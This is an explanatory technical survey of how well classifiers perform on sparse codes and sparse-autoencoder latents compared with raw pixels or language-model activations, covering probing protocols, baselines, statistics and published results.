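*The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) separated learning a dictionary from using it to encode an input, two steps that sparse coding combines. Coates and Ng cut CIFAR-10 images into overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels, each described by 108 numbers, and built dictionaries of 1,600 elements in several ways. They then paired every dictionary with every encoder, averaged the codes within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier.

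The simplest encoder was soft thresholding, which takes the dot product of the patch with each dictionary element, subtracts a fixed threshold and replaces negative results with zero. Coates and Ng kept positive and negative responses as separate entries for all their encoders. The table shows the accuracy for some of the pairs.

| Dictionary | Sparse coding | Soft threshold | 10 active entries | 1 active entry |
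|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| Random image patches | 76.6% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Learned by sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% | 71.5% | 68.8% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 70.8% |

Changing the encoder changes the result by about eight points in most rows. Changing the dictionary usually matters less, and patches copied at random from the training images are nearly as good as a learned dictionary. Coates and Ng conclude that the dictionary mainly has to cover the input space, so that some elements lie near any given patch. The encoders in the two right-hand columns, which put a hard limit on the number of active entries, perform worst.

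Full sparse coding clearly outperformed soft thresholding when labels were scarce. On Caltech-101, with 30 labelled images per category and a dictionary learned by sparse coding, sparse coding reached 72.6% accuracy and soft thresholding 67.7%. On CIFAR-10, sparse coding was well ahead with few labels but almost equal to soft thresholding with many.

Soft thresholding also produces zeros, so this seems to conflict with the finding that dense responses are just as good. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues investigated by rerunning Coates and Ng's code in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (2014). Setting the threshold to zero lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.8%, so some sparsification did help in that system. It stopped helping when they used greyscale patches that did not overlap, or when there were very few filters. They argue that overlapping patches and colour channels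 repeat much of the same information, and that removing weak responses helps only when there is such redundancy.

### Soft thresholding as one step of sparse coding

Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, explained why such a cheap encoder can match sparse coding. Suppose we want to minimise the sparse coding objective without allowing negative entries in z. One standard method, proximal gradient descent, starts at z = 0 and repeats an update. With a step size of 1, it replaces z with z + Dᵀ(x − Dz), which moves z in the direction that reduces the squared error. It then subtracts λ from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. Since z starts at 0, the first update gives

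z = max(0, Dᵀx − λ)

This is soft thresholding. It is also a ReLU encoder whose weight matrix is the transpose of the dictionary and whose biases all equal −λ.

Later updates correct for overlap between dictionary elements. For example, suppose d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, λ is 0.1, and the input is d₁. The first update gives the code (0.9, 0.7), because the input also points largely along d₂. The full solution is (0.9, 0), because the first entry already accounts for nearly all of the input. The squared reconstruction error is 0.39 for the one-step code and 0.01 for the full solution. A linear classifier can still separate d₁ from d₂ using their one-step codes, because the code for d₂ would be (0.7, 0.9).

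Mairal and colleagues show that soft thresholding gives the exact solution if all the elements are perpendicular. Makhzani and Frey proved a similar result for TopK encoders. A single pass finds the correct k active entries if k times the largest overlap between any two elements is at most half the ratio of the smallest active entry to the largest. For example, if the active entries are equal in size and no overlap exceeds 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active entries.

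Denil also stopped several methods after 1 to 100 updates and tested the codes on CIFAR-10 and another set of photographs. The codes produced after one update gave the best classification and the worst reconstruction. This does not prove that further updates harm classification, because Denil had chosen the settings to maximise accuracy after one update. But in these experiments, reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of classification accuracy.

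### Small distortions and cancelling elements

In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, Luther and Seung (2022) found that fully optimised sparse codes have a weakness, which is their sensitivity to small changes in an image. Using MNIST, they learned dictionaries with 784 elements, as many as there are pixels, and computed each digit's code almost exactly. They changed each image very slightly by adding random noise, blending it with another image, or warping it. To measure sensitivity, they divided the change in the code by the change in the pixels.

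A representation for recognising digits should change less when an image is warped, which leaves the digit the same, than when it is moved towards another image, usually of a different digit. The sparse codes changed more under the warp at every level of sparsity tested. Raw pixels change equally in both cases by definition. The hidden layer of a small network trained to recognise digits changed less under the warp.

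The cause is that some active dictionary elements nearly cancel. Let two active elements have length 1 and a dot product of c. If c is close to 1, the difference d₁ − d₂ is a very short vector, with a length of √(2(1 − c)). But when the image changes by d₁ − d₂, one entry of the code rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, a change of length √2. The code therefore magnifies the change in the image by

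1/√(1 − c)

For one digit that Luther and Seung examined, the largest overlap between two active elements was about 0.6, which would magnify a change in the image 1.6 times. Combinations of many elements can cancel more completely than a pair. The worst combination of that digit's 122 active elements magnified a change 6.3 times, as much as a pair with an overlap of 0.975 would. Warps are magnified because similar elements are often distorted versions of each other, such as the same stroke in slightly different places, so the difference between them looks like a small shift. Random noise falls mostly in directions that do not affect the code.

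This instability comes from solving the sparse coding problem fully. By the same algebra, if both entries stay active, soft thresholding with the same dictionary shrinks the change d₁ − d₂, multiplying it by √(1 − c). An SAE usually has separate encoder weights, so its sensitivity depends on those weights.

Luther and Seung then trained classifiers with between 1 and 3,000 labelled examples per digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 97.5% accuracy on pixels, but did worse on sparse codes at every number of labels. Comparing only the directions of the codes narrowed the gap but did not close it.

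Linear classifiers did better on sparse codes than on pixels with more than about ten labeled examples per digit, and slightly worse with fewer. But the sparse codes never beat the output of a network with two layers of random weights, and that output did no worse than pixels even when labels were scarce. The comparison did not match widths, since the random network had 7,840 outputs, ten times as many as the sparse code. Even so, it shows that a linear classifier's gain over pixels is no evidence that the learned dictionary has captured anything meaningful.

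The poor results with few labels appear to contradict Coates and Ng, who found sparse coding strongest in that case. However, they compared it with soft thresholding rather than pixels, and they averaged the codes over large regions of the image, which should make small shifts matter less.

### Too much sparsity

In Luther and Seung's experiments, increasing the sparsity made classification only somewhat worse, and only when labels were few. *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (Falez, Tirilly and colleagues, 2019) had reported a far larger drop in autoencoders with 64 latents. It measured sparsity on a scale from 0, when all latents are equally active, to 1, when only one is active. The autoencoders' usual codes scored 0.35, the same as a code with about 31 equally active latents, and a linear classifier on them reached 57.6% on CIFAR-10. When the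 sparsity score was forced to between 0.8 and 0.9, equivalent to roughly three to six active latents, accuracy fell to between 35.5% and 41.0%, close to the 37.8% that a linear classifier reached on raw pixels.

They changed several training settings at once to get these codes, so sparsity may not be the only cause. In the same study, a spiking neural network, whose units communicate through timed pulses, reached 48.3% accuracy with 64 units and a sparseness of 0.87. Making its codes less sparse lowered accuracy slightly.

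### Pixels and activations

Most of the successes above are gains over raw pixels, which are poor inputs for a linear classifier. The brightness of one pixel is weak evidence of which object is in the picture, and moving the object slightly changes which pixels are bright. That is why logistic regression on pixels misclassified 23% of the NORB images, and why even a random nonlinear layer helps.

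An SAE for a language model takes in activations that many nonlinear layers have already processed. The model applies a linear map to its final activation to score each possible next token, so training encourages useful information to take a form that a linear map can read. A nonlinear expansion therefore has less to add to activations than to pixels, while anything the encoder discards can still lower accuracy. A sparse code's gain over pixels is a poor reason to expect an SAE's code to beat the activation it came from.

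In Luther and Seung's experiments, the hidden layer of the trained network gave better accuracy than pixels, sparse codes or the random network, with both kinds of classifier and every number of labels. But the network had learned from digit labels, and Luther and Seung did not compute sparse codes of its hidden layer, which would have been the counterpart of an SAE. The closest older parallel is Rigamonti and colleagues' comparison of dense filter responses with sparse codes built from the same filters. The sparse codes did better only under strong random noise.

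## How is the loss measured?

An experimenter can measure the loss by training the same kind of probe on each vector along the path from activation to reconstruction and comparing the scores. For one SAE and one label, the steps are:

1. Split the labelled texts once into training, validation and test sets, and use this split for every probe.
2. Run the language model on each text and save the activation x at the chosen layer and token. Run x through the SAE and save the code z, the reconstruction x̂ and the error term e.
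3. Rank the latents by how well they separate the training examples, and select the top k.
4. Train a logistic regression on each of five inputs: x, x̂, all of z, the k selected latents, and e. Try the same number of regularisation strengths for each, and keep the one with the highest AUC on the validation set.
5. Score each of the five probes once on the test set.

Deshpande ran most of this protocol, without the error term, on SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Deshpande's "representation ladder" covers 113 labelling tasks, with probes on x, x̂, all of z, and 5, 2 or 1 latents.

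### What each gap isolates

The activation x and the reconstruction x̂ have the same number of entries, so probes on them need about the same amount of data. A lower score on x̂ therefore suggests that the reconstruction has lost information the probe could use. The experimenter has to train a new probe on x̂, because reusing the weights from x would instead test whether x̂ can replace x in a finished system.

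A probe on z cannot replace this comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, which ruins the reconstruction. Probes on five latents had an accuracy of 0.881 both before and after the shuffle, because they never use the decoder. A probe on z can also detect a label that is missing from x̂. For example, if two latents have the same decoder direction, a probe can tell which of them fired from z but not from x̂.

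The difference between the probe's scores on x and on all of z measures how much worse a linear probe predicts the label from the code. It can be negative, since encoding sometimes makes a label easier to predict. A low score on z may only mean that there were too few texts to fit so many weights. Training on half of the texts and then on all of them shows whether the score is still rising with more data. If it isn't, the next step is to train a small neural network on z. If the network predicts the label well and logistic regression doesn't, z contains the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. If the network also does poorly, the encoder has probably discarded the information, although a larger network might still find it.

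Another probe, trained on the encoder's output before σ is applied, can help locate the step that causes the gap. This output, W_enc x + b_enc, is a linear function of x, so any drop in score between it and z must come from σ. Olson, Hinck and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. Skipping σ improved classification for the SAEs with the sparsest codes, and even those trained with strict L1 penalties then reached high accuracy.

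Finally, the gap between using all of z and using only k selected latents measures how concentrated the label information is. It is best to try several values of k, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with values from 1 to 512. The gap can overstate how spread out the information is, because the selection rule may miss the best set of k latents. For example, choosing the latents with the largest difference in average value between classes favours latents with large values, and may pick several that carry the same evidence.

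### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to sort emails from its customers by five labels. All the AUCs in this table are invented.

| Label | x | x̂ | All of z, linear | All of z, small network | 8 latents | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Sarcastic | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Contradicts an earlier email | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
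| Formal | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Urgent | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The sparse code keeps the information needed to predict the refund label and concentrates it in a few latents, so the company could use a classifier with eight latents as inputs and inspect each one.

The encoder has discarded most of the evidence of sarcasm. Neither kind of probe recovers it from z, and if more training texts do not help, no classifier will recover it.

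The code z contains the evidence that an email contradicts an earlier one, since the small network scores almost as well on z as the linear probe does on x. But a linear probe recovers less of that evidence from z than from x.

For formality, the only large drop in accuracy occurs when the classifier uses eight latents instead of all of z, so the label is spread over many latents. Using all of z loses no accuracy.

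Urgency shows no loss to speak of, even though a probe on the error term scores 0.90.

### What a probe on the error term shows

A good score on e does not show that the code lacks the label. For the activation (10a, b) and the code with one latent per point, always 10% too small, the error term is

e = (a, 0.1b)

A linear probe can read both a and b perfectly from either e or z. The error term here is just a scaled-down copy of the activation.

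Real error terms also depend systematically on the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined Gemma Scope SAEs of many widths and sparsity levels and found that a linear function of x predicts between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of e. Probes on e could therefore probably read at least some labels.

A more informative test is to train a linear probe on z and e together and compare it with one trained on z alone. Since x is a weighted sum of the entries of z and e plus a constant, the joint probe can in principle match any linear probe on x. If it scores higher than the probe on z, the error term contains evidence that a linear probe could not get from the code. In the invented example, adding e would help with both sarcasm and contradictions but barely change the score for urgency. Because it would help with both, the small network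 is still needed to tell whether information is missing from z or present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Selecting latents and tuning probes

Selecting latents with the help of test labels makes the code look better than it is. If 131,000 latents contained only independent random numbers, the best one would still have an AUC of about 0.75 on a test set of 100 texts, half of them positive, and about 0.56 on a test set of 2,000. The smallest test sets of Kantamneni and colleagues have 100 examples, so they rank latents on training data only. They acknowledge a slight leak from using average test scores to choose which SAEs and values of k to study. Chance has little effect on an average over 113 datasets, but a stricter design would make that choice on validation data as well.

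The experimenter also has to tune regularisation separately for each input. The code has far more entries than x, and their typical size differs from that of x's entries, so a penalty that suits one input may make a probe on the other much less accurate. Poor results from a badly tuned probe on z could then be mistaken for information lost in the code. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths for each probe, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. With more than 128 training examples, they held out a fifth of them to choose the strength. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, which holds out each sixth of the data in turn and averages the results. They used an L2 penalty for x and an L1 penalty for the codes, so part of any gap between the two could come from the type of penalty. Trying both types on both inputs would show whether it does.

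### Equal access to the text

If one probe reads a single token and the other reads the whole text, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when every probe read only the last token. They then pooled the SAE codes on 60 datasets by taking each latent's maximum over all tokens, while the baseline still read only the last token. With this change, the SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6% of the time.

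Taking the maximum of each entry of x would not have made the comparison fair. It suits latents, which are meant to fire when something is present, but single entries of x rarely mean anything by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues instead gave the baseline a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets each token's weight αₜ, and another learned vector, v, maps each token's activation to evidence for the label. When validation data was used to choose between pooled and last-token probes for both the SAE and its baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

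Equal pooling therefore means equal access to the tokens and equal effort in finding a good way to combine them. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this experiment does not explain every disagreement between published studies, because the studies also use different models, datasets and classifiers.

### Baselines without a trained dictionary

An SAE probe with 64 inputs may do well simply because fewer inputs make overfitting less likely. To check this, the experimenter can compare it with a probe trained on the first 64 components from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For x̂, the corresponding baseline is a reconstruction from as many principal components as the SAE has active latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the reconstruction error of 64 components with that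 of 64 active latents. Outside the largest component, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better than PCA did. A comparison of probes could give a different result.

A random dictionary tests whether training the SAE helped. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three partly random versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns.
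- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions stay random while its thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B with the same data and settings as ordinary SAEs, then tested classifiers that used a single latent. With a BatchTopK encoder and an L0 of 225, the ordinary SAE and the frozen-decoder version both had an accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version had 0.65. Random guessing would give 0.50.

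Chanin used a harsher control than Korznikov and colleagues and found a larger difference between the trained and randomised SAEs. The control randomises both the encoder and the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, then sets one threshold for all latents to keep L0 at about 125. Probes on five latents had an accuracy of 0.745 with the randomised SAE and 0.881 with the trained one. The two results are compatible, since Korznikov and colleagues let part of each SAE learn and used different tasks and fewer latents.

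Korznikov and colleagues explain their result by the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will point roughly towards a given concept by chance. These latents will still detect the concept in new texts, unlike latents that score well only because they were selected on test data. The random code is computed from x and can retain much of its information, so Chanin's term for the random SAE's score, a "no-information floor", is misleading. Coates and Ng similarly found that random image patches served almost as well as a learned dictionary. If a random dictionary matches a trained one, training added nothing for that label, but both codes may still contain the information needed to predict it.

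### Seeds, intervals and ceilings

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. In five models that Delisle and Tan studied, only 47% to 63% of latents had a close match in another training run. How well a single SAE captures a given label can therefore depend on its starting weights. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design that arranges the dictionary in nested levels, with three random seeds each. On a common benchmark that uses single-latent probes, a different variant scored best with each seed.

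Rerunning the probes on one fixed SAE reveals a smaller source of noise. Chanin did this five times for a large set of classification tasks with five latents per probe, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. For two SAEs with one run each, the smallest reliable difference at the 95% level is

2.78 × √2 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from five runs. For single-latent probes on a smaller set of tasks, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035. These figures leave out variation between training seeds, so a difference must be larger to support a claim about a type of SAE.

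The same test texts tend to be hard or easy for both probes, so the probes' errors are correlated. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC should therefore be paired, which means resampling the same texts for both probes and recomputing the difference each time. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.010 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.0045. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give 0.014, which could hide a real loss.

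Related tasks also need to be resampled together, because three labels drawn from one news dataset, for example, are not independent evidence. Deshpande grouped the 113 tasks into 60 families, averaged ten runs of each probe, and resampled whole families 10,000 times. When two SAEs were compared using five-latent probes, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC was −0.0069 to −0.0012. The interval is narrow, but Deshpande notes that it applies only to that pair of trained SAEs.

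The tasks also have to be hard enough. For the phrases "living room", "social security" and "credit card", the last-token baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues had an AUC of 1.000. No SAE can improve on that, and an SAE could lose much of the evidence without lowering the score, because so much of it is redundant. Chanin found the same problem with artificial activations built from known features. Probes on 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, yet the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If the probe on x scores near 1, the experimenter can use fewer training texts or choose a subtler label. A task on which x itself scores 0.55 is also unsuitable, because the SAE has almost no evidence to lose.

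### The quiver of arrows

A practitioner may care less about what the code keeps than about whether an SAE is worth having. Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test for this called the "quiver of arrows", where the quiver is the set of methods a practitioner could try and each arrow is one method.

Their baseline quiver has five methods, all reading raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they choose the method with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC. They then add SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the procedure. The benefit of the SAE is

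test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes − test AUC of the method chosen without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best baseline has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, while an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.88. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC, and the benefit, measured in test AUC, would be −0.02. An extra option can therefore lower the test AUC if its validation score is misleadingly high. Choosing by test AUC would hide this, because adding options could then never lower the result.

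The test measures whether the SAE probe is useful to a practitioner, not how much information the code keeps. If the SAE probe had an AUC of only 0.60 on both sets, the practitioner would ignore it and the benefit would be zero. The benefit would also be zero if the code kept everything and its probe matched the best baseline. An SAE that discarded some evidence could even bring a benefit if its code were easier to learn from with few training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes brought no consistent benefit is therefore about usefulness, and measuring the gap between x and z requires a direct comparison.

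They mention that their design may be biased against SAEs, because it adds several SAE probes at once and each one is another chance for a lucky validation score. But they report that SAE probes also do worse when test scores are compared directly, without the quiver. Adding the same number of random-dictionary probes would show how much harm comes from the extra choices alone.

The method also needs validation data that resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore do not use the method when they corrupt the training labels or test on a different kind of text. Instead, they compare logistic regression trained directly on x with one SAE probe.

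### Why reconstruction error and language-model loss are not enough

Researchers already report reconstruction error for almost every SAE, and it would be convenient if it could replace all these probes. The (10a, b) example showed why it cannot, and real models contain extreme versions of that example. At a few tokens, some entries of the activation take enormous values, known as massive activations, which can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, as Delisle and Tan found, then

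unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance (w = 0.97), so the usual score understates the error on the rest by a factor of about 33. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890. The SAEs for that model explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The missing third could hold the evidence for many labels or for none, and finding out requires probes.

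Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether a label has its own latent. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. A probe on the full dictionary might still detect a feature that has no latent of its own, but a probe on a single latent would probably detect it poorly.

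The other common measure is language-model loss. Researchers replace x with x̂ inside the running model and record how much worse the model predicts the next token, averaged over ordinary text. If a label matters for one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss at that token by one bit, the average loss rises by only 0.001 bits. The loss may not change at all if the model represents a label but hardly uses it to predict text.

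Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use this replacement to certify SAEs. They derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss from the loss with x̂ in place, the typical change in loss and a few correction terms. They call the certificate informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. They present this as a test of whether the SAE preserves the model's predictive behaviour, but an SAE could pass it after losing the information about almost any particular label.

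Even as a measure of behaviour, the average can miss a failure on a particular task. Deshpande compared standard SAEs for GPT-2 with SAEs trained to preserve linear readouts. The modified SAEs disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text 1% to 3% less than the standard SAEs did, but they lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points more on prompts that require choosing between two names.

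## Do classifiers do worse on sparse codes than on raw activations?

Classifiers usually do slightly worse on sparse codes than on raw activations when both use the same token. The broadest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because probes on raw activations did best there, and repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B.

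The SAE probes used either 16 latents, which keeps a probe easy to inspect, or 128, which makes it more accurate. Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and ample training data, adding SAE probes to the quiver slightly lowered the average test AUC. The quiver procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the results could change only on those tasks. The SAE probes must therefore have done worse there, on average, than the methods they replaced, despite their better validation scores.

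Kantamneni and Engels had expected SAE probes to do worse here than probes on x. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that they thought an SAE's advantages would appear only where a good probe on x is hard to learn. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again had no significant advantage, although they did notably well on a few tasks.

Classifiers do slightly worse on sparse codes than on raw activations. Across the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores, logistic regression on x has an average AUC 0.015 higher than a probe on 128 SAE latents. The regression on x scores at least 0.99 on 21 of these datasets, which leaves little room for a gap. On the other 25, the gap averages 0.025. The largest gap, 0.068, is for telling whether two sentences paraphrase each other. The SAE probe is clearly ahead on only one dataset, of true-or-false questions about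 common sense, where it leads by 0.013.

### Lost or spread out?

These gaps may arise because evidence is lost or because it is spread over more than 128 latents. For some tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also report the AUC of the best single latent, which roughly indicates how concentrated the evidence is.

| Label | x | 128 latents | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
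| Fake news | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.816 |
| Headline from Trump's presidency | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.812 |
| Question about someone's beliefs | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.638 |

Going from x to 128 latents lowers the score by at most 0.023. Going down to one latent barely lowers it for "living room" but lowers it by about a third of a point for beliefs. The single latents come from a sparser SAE than the sets of 128, so the last two columns differ in more than the number of latents, but most of the information a very small probe loses on these labels is still in the code.

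A single latent can score highly by tracking something that correlates with the label rather than the label itself. The best latent for distinguishing ChatGPT text from human text fires mainly on punctuation, which works because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset tend to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent separates news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracks the length of the text.

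In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one reader argued that a probe on raw activations could outperform a probe on SAE latents even if the SAE were perfect. A model may not represent whether one sentence follows from another as a single feature, at layer 20 or anywhere else. A probe on raw activations can still do fairly well by combining many directions that are weakly related to the answer, which a probe on a few latents cannot do. The reader proposed testing every method at several layers. Someone agreed in a reply that this could matter in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference.

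The individual scores partly support the argument. The gap between x and 128 latents is 0.068 for paraphrases and 0.049 for sentence pairs where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, but at most 0.003 for the listed tasks that involve detecting a fixed phrase. However, scores on the phrase tasks are close to the maximum, and gaps of about 0.05 also appear for hate speech and one category of disease. A probe on the full dictionary would be a better test because it could combine weak evidence from every latent.

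*Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a blog post on a project from late 2023, used the whole code. It prompted two small Pythia models to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, then trained logistic regression on either the last token's activation or its code. The classifiers trained on codes did worse at every layer tested. Yet the reconstructions looked fairly accurate, with cosine similarities to the original activations of 0.92 to 0.94 in the smaller model.

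A reader reran the experiment and found that, in the early layers, the probes on the codes also had low accuracy on their training data. Overfitting would have produced high training accuracy, since a probe with thousands of inputs and about 1,000 examples should fit its training set easily. The layer-2 SAE activated the same two latents on every review, so the probe had only two nonzero inputs. In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active across the reviews, but probes on the codes still did worse than probes on raw activations. These SAEs were early and poor, so the result is better evidence of how badly an encoder can fail on one kind of text than of how current SAEs perform.

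### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that SAE probes would do better than probes on raw activations when the training data is poor. If a few latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to them has fewer ways to overfit, which might make up for the information the encoder loses.

The experiments covered 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 texts, and 19 class balances, from 5% to 95% positive, with the same balance in the test set. Adding SAE probes to the methods the selection procedure could choose from brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, on either model. The procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but with only a few examples, many methods have a perfect validation score, and the tie-breaking rule favoured the SAE.

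To test the effect of label noise, between 0% and 50% of the training labels were flipped at random, while the test labels were left clean. Logistic regression on the raw activations was then compared with a probe on 128 SAE latents. The SAE probe won on many datasets but lost on average, and it struggled as the noise increased. In an earlier analysis, SAE probes had appeared to have an advantage because the comparison used the best test scores each approach reached. That advantage disappeared when the method had to be chosen using validation scores.

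Random flips imitate real labelling errors only crudely, because real errors often follow a pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found real errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from an SAE with about a million latents, detects the ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76. Some of the sentences it classifies differently from CoLA are plainly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA marks as grammatical. Logistic regression on x also flagged that sentence.

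To measure the errors, the researchers asked three language models to label 1,000 sentences and took the majority answer as the true label. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's labels are wrong. (When CoLA's creators had native speakers check the labels, the speakers disagreed with 13% of them.) The researchers then compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: logistic regression on x, a probe on 128 latents and a probe on the single latent. All three had about the same accuracy against the corrected labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single-latent probe did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, and logistic regression on x did much worse.

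A likely explanation is that a probe with thousands of weights can learn labelling mistakes that follow a pattern, while a probe with one weight can hardly do so. But since overall accuracy was equal, the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled and both probes are right on 75% of all sentences. If the latent is right on 60% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on 80% of the rest. If the probe on x is right on only 30% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on 90% of the rest. CoLA's own labels are the extreme case, since they are wrong on all the mislabelled sentences and right on all the others.

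The corrected labels also contain mistakes. The three models rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English. The latent fires on that sentence too, so part of its success may come from making the same errors as the models on unusual word order.

### Reading the whole text

Most of the studies that favour sparse codes let the probe use every token. Evidence for a label can appear at a single token in the middle of a text, and the last token's activation contains it only if the model has carried it forward. Max-pooling, which takes each latent's largest value over the text, is a simple way to collect such evidence.

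Suppose a text of 100 tokens has one toxic word, and a latent is 5 at that word and 0 everywhere else. The latent's maximum over the text is 5, wherever the word appears. Entries of the raw activation x, however, are rarely zero. If an entry varies from token to token like a draw from a standard normal distribution, the largest of its 100 values is about 2.5 regardless of the text's content. A shift of 0.5 at the toxic word would rarely change that maximum.

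An attention-pooled probe avoids the problem. If the toxic word scores 6 along the probe's learned vector q and the other 99 tokens each score 0, the word gets about 80% of the weight.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known early success for sparse codes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). To detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, they trained logistic regression on prompts written by a language model, using either raw activations or sparse codes from the middle layer. With max-pooling, the codes matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic prompts. On another set, labelled "human", using the last token worked better than pooling. In a larger experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million-latent SAE, raw activations were slightly ahead on the "human" set. They called the work preliminary and described raw activations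 as a strong baseline.

The study favoured the codes in two ways. The SAEs had trained on extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset except the "human" one, and the baseline used max-pooling on the entries of x, which suits x badly. Bricken and colleagues suspected that pooling contributed to overfitting on the codes, since it gives the probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. One influential latent fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, which happened to be common in the harmless synthetic prompts. Removing that latent and retraining lowered the scores on most of the synthetic sets but not on the "human" set.

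They also trained a probe on the error term. By itself, it did about as well as probes on the codes or on x, which they tentatively attribute to shrinkage from the L1 penalty. Where a probe on the codes did worse than one on x, adding the error probe's predictions to its inputs closed the gap.

A decision tree classifies by testing one input at a time, so it needs inputs that are informative individually. Trees on codes beat trees on raw activations, but logistic regression beat both. The simplest tree tested for dangerous pathogens, spraying a substance into the air, and keeping a pathogen alive. A user who needs to explain a classifier's decisions might accept a lower score for a tree that is this easy to understand.

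Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported larger gains. They used Gemma 2 models on safety tasks such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each latent over all tokens, binarised the totals by setting those above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained logistic regression on the full dictionary. They measured performance by macro F1, which is F1 averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positives that the classifier finds.

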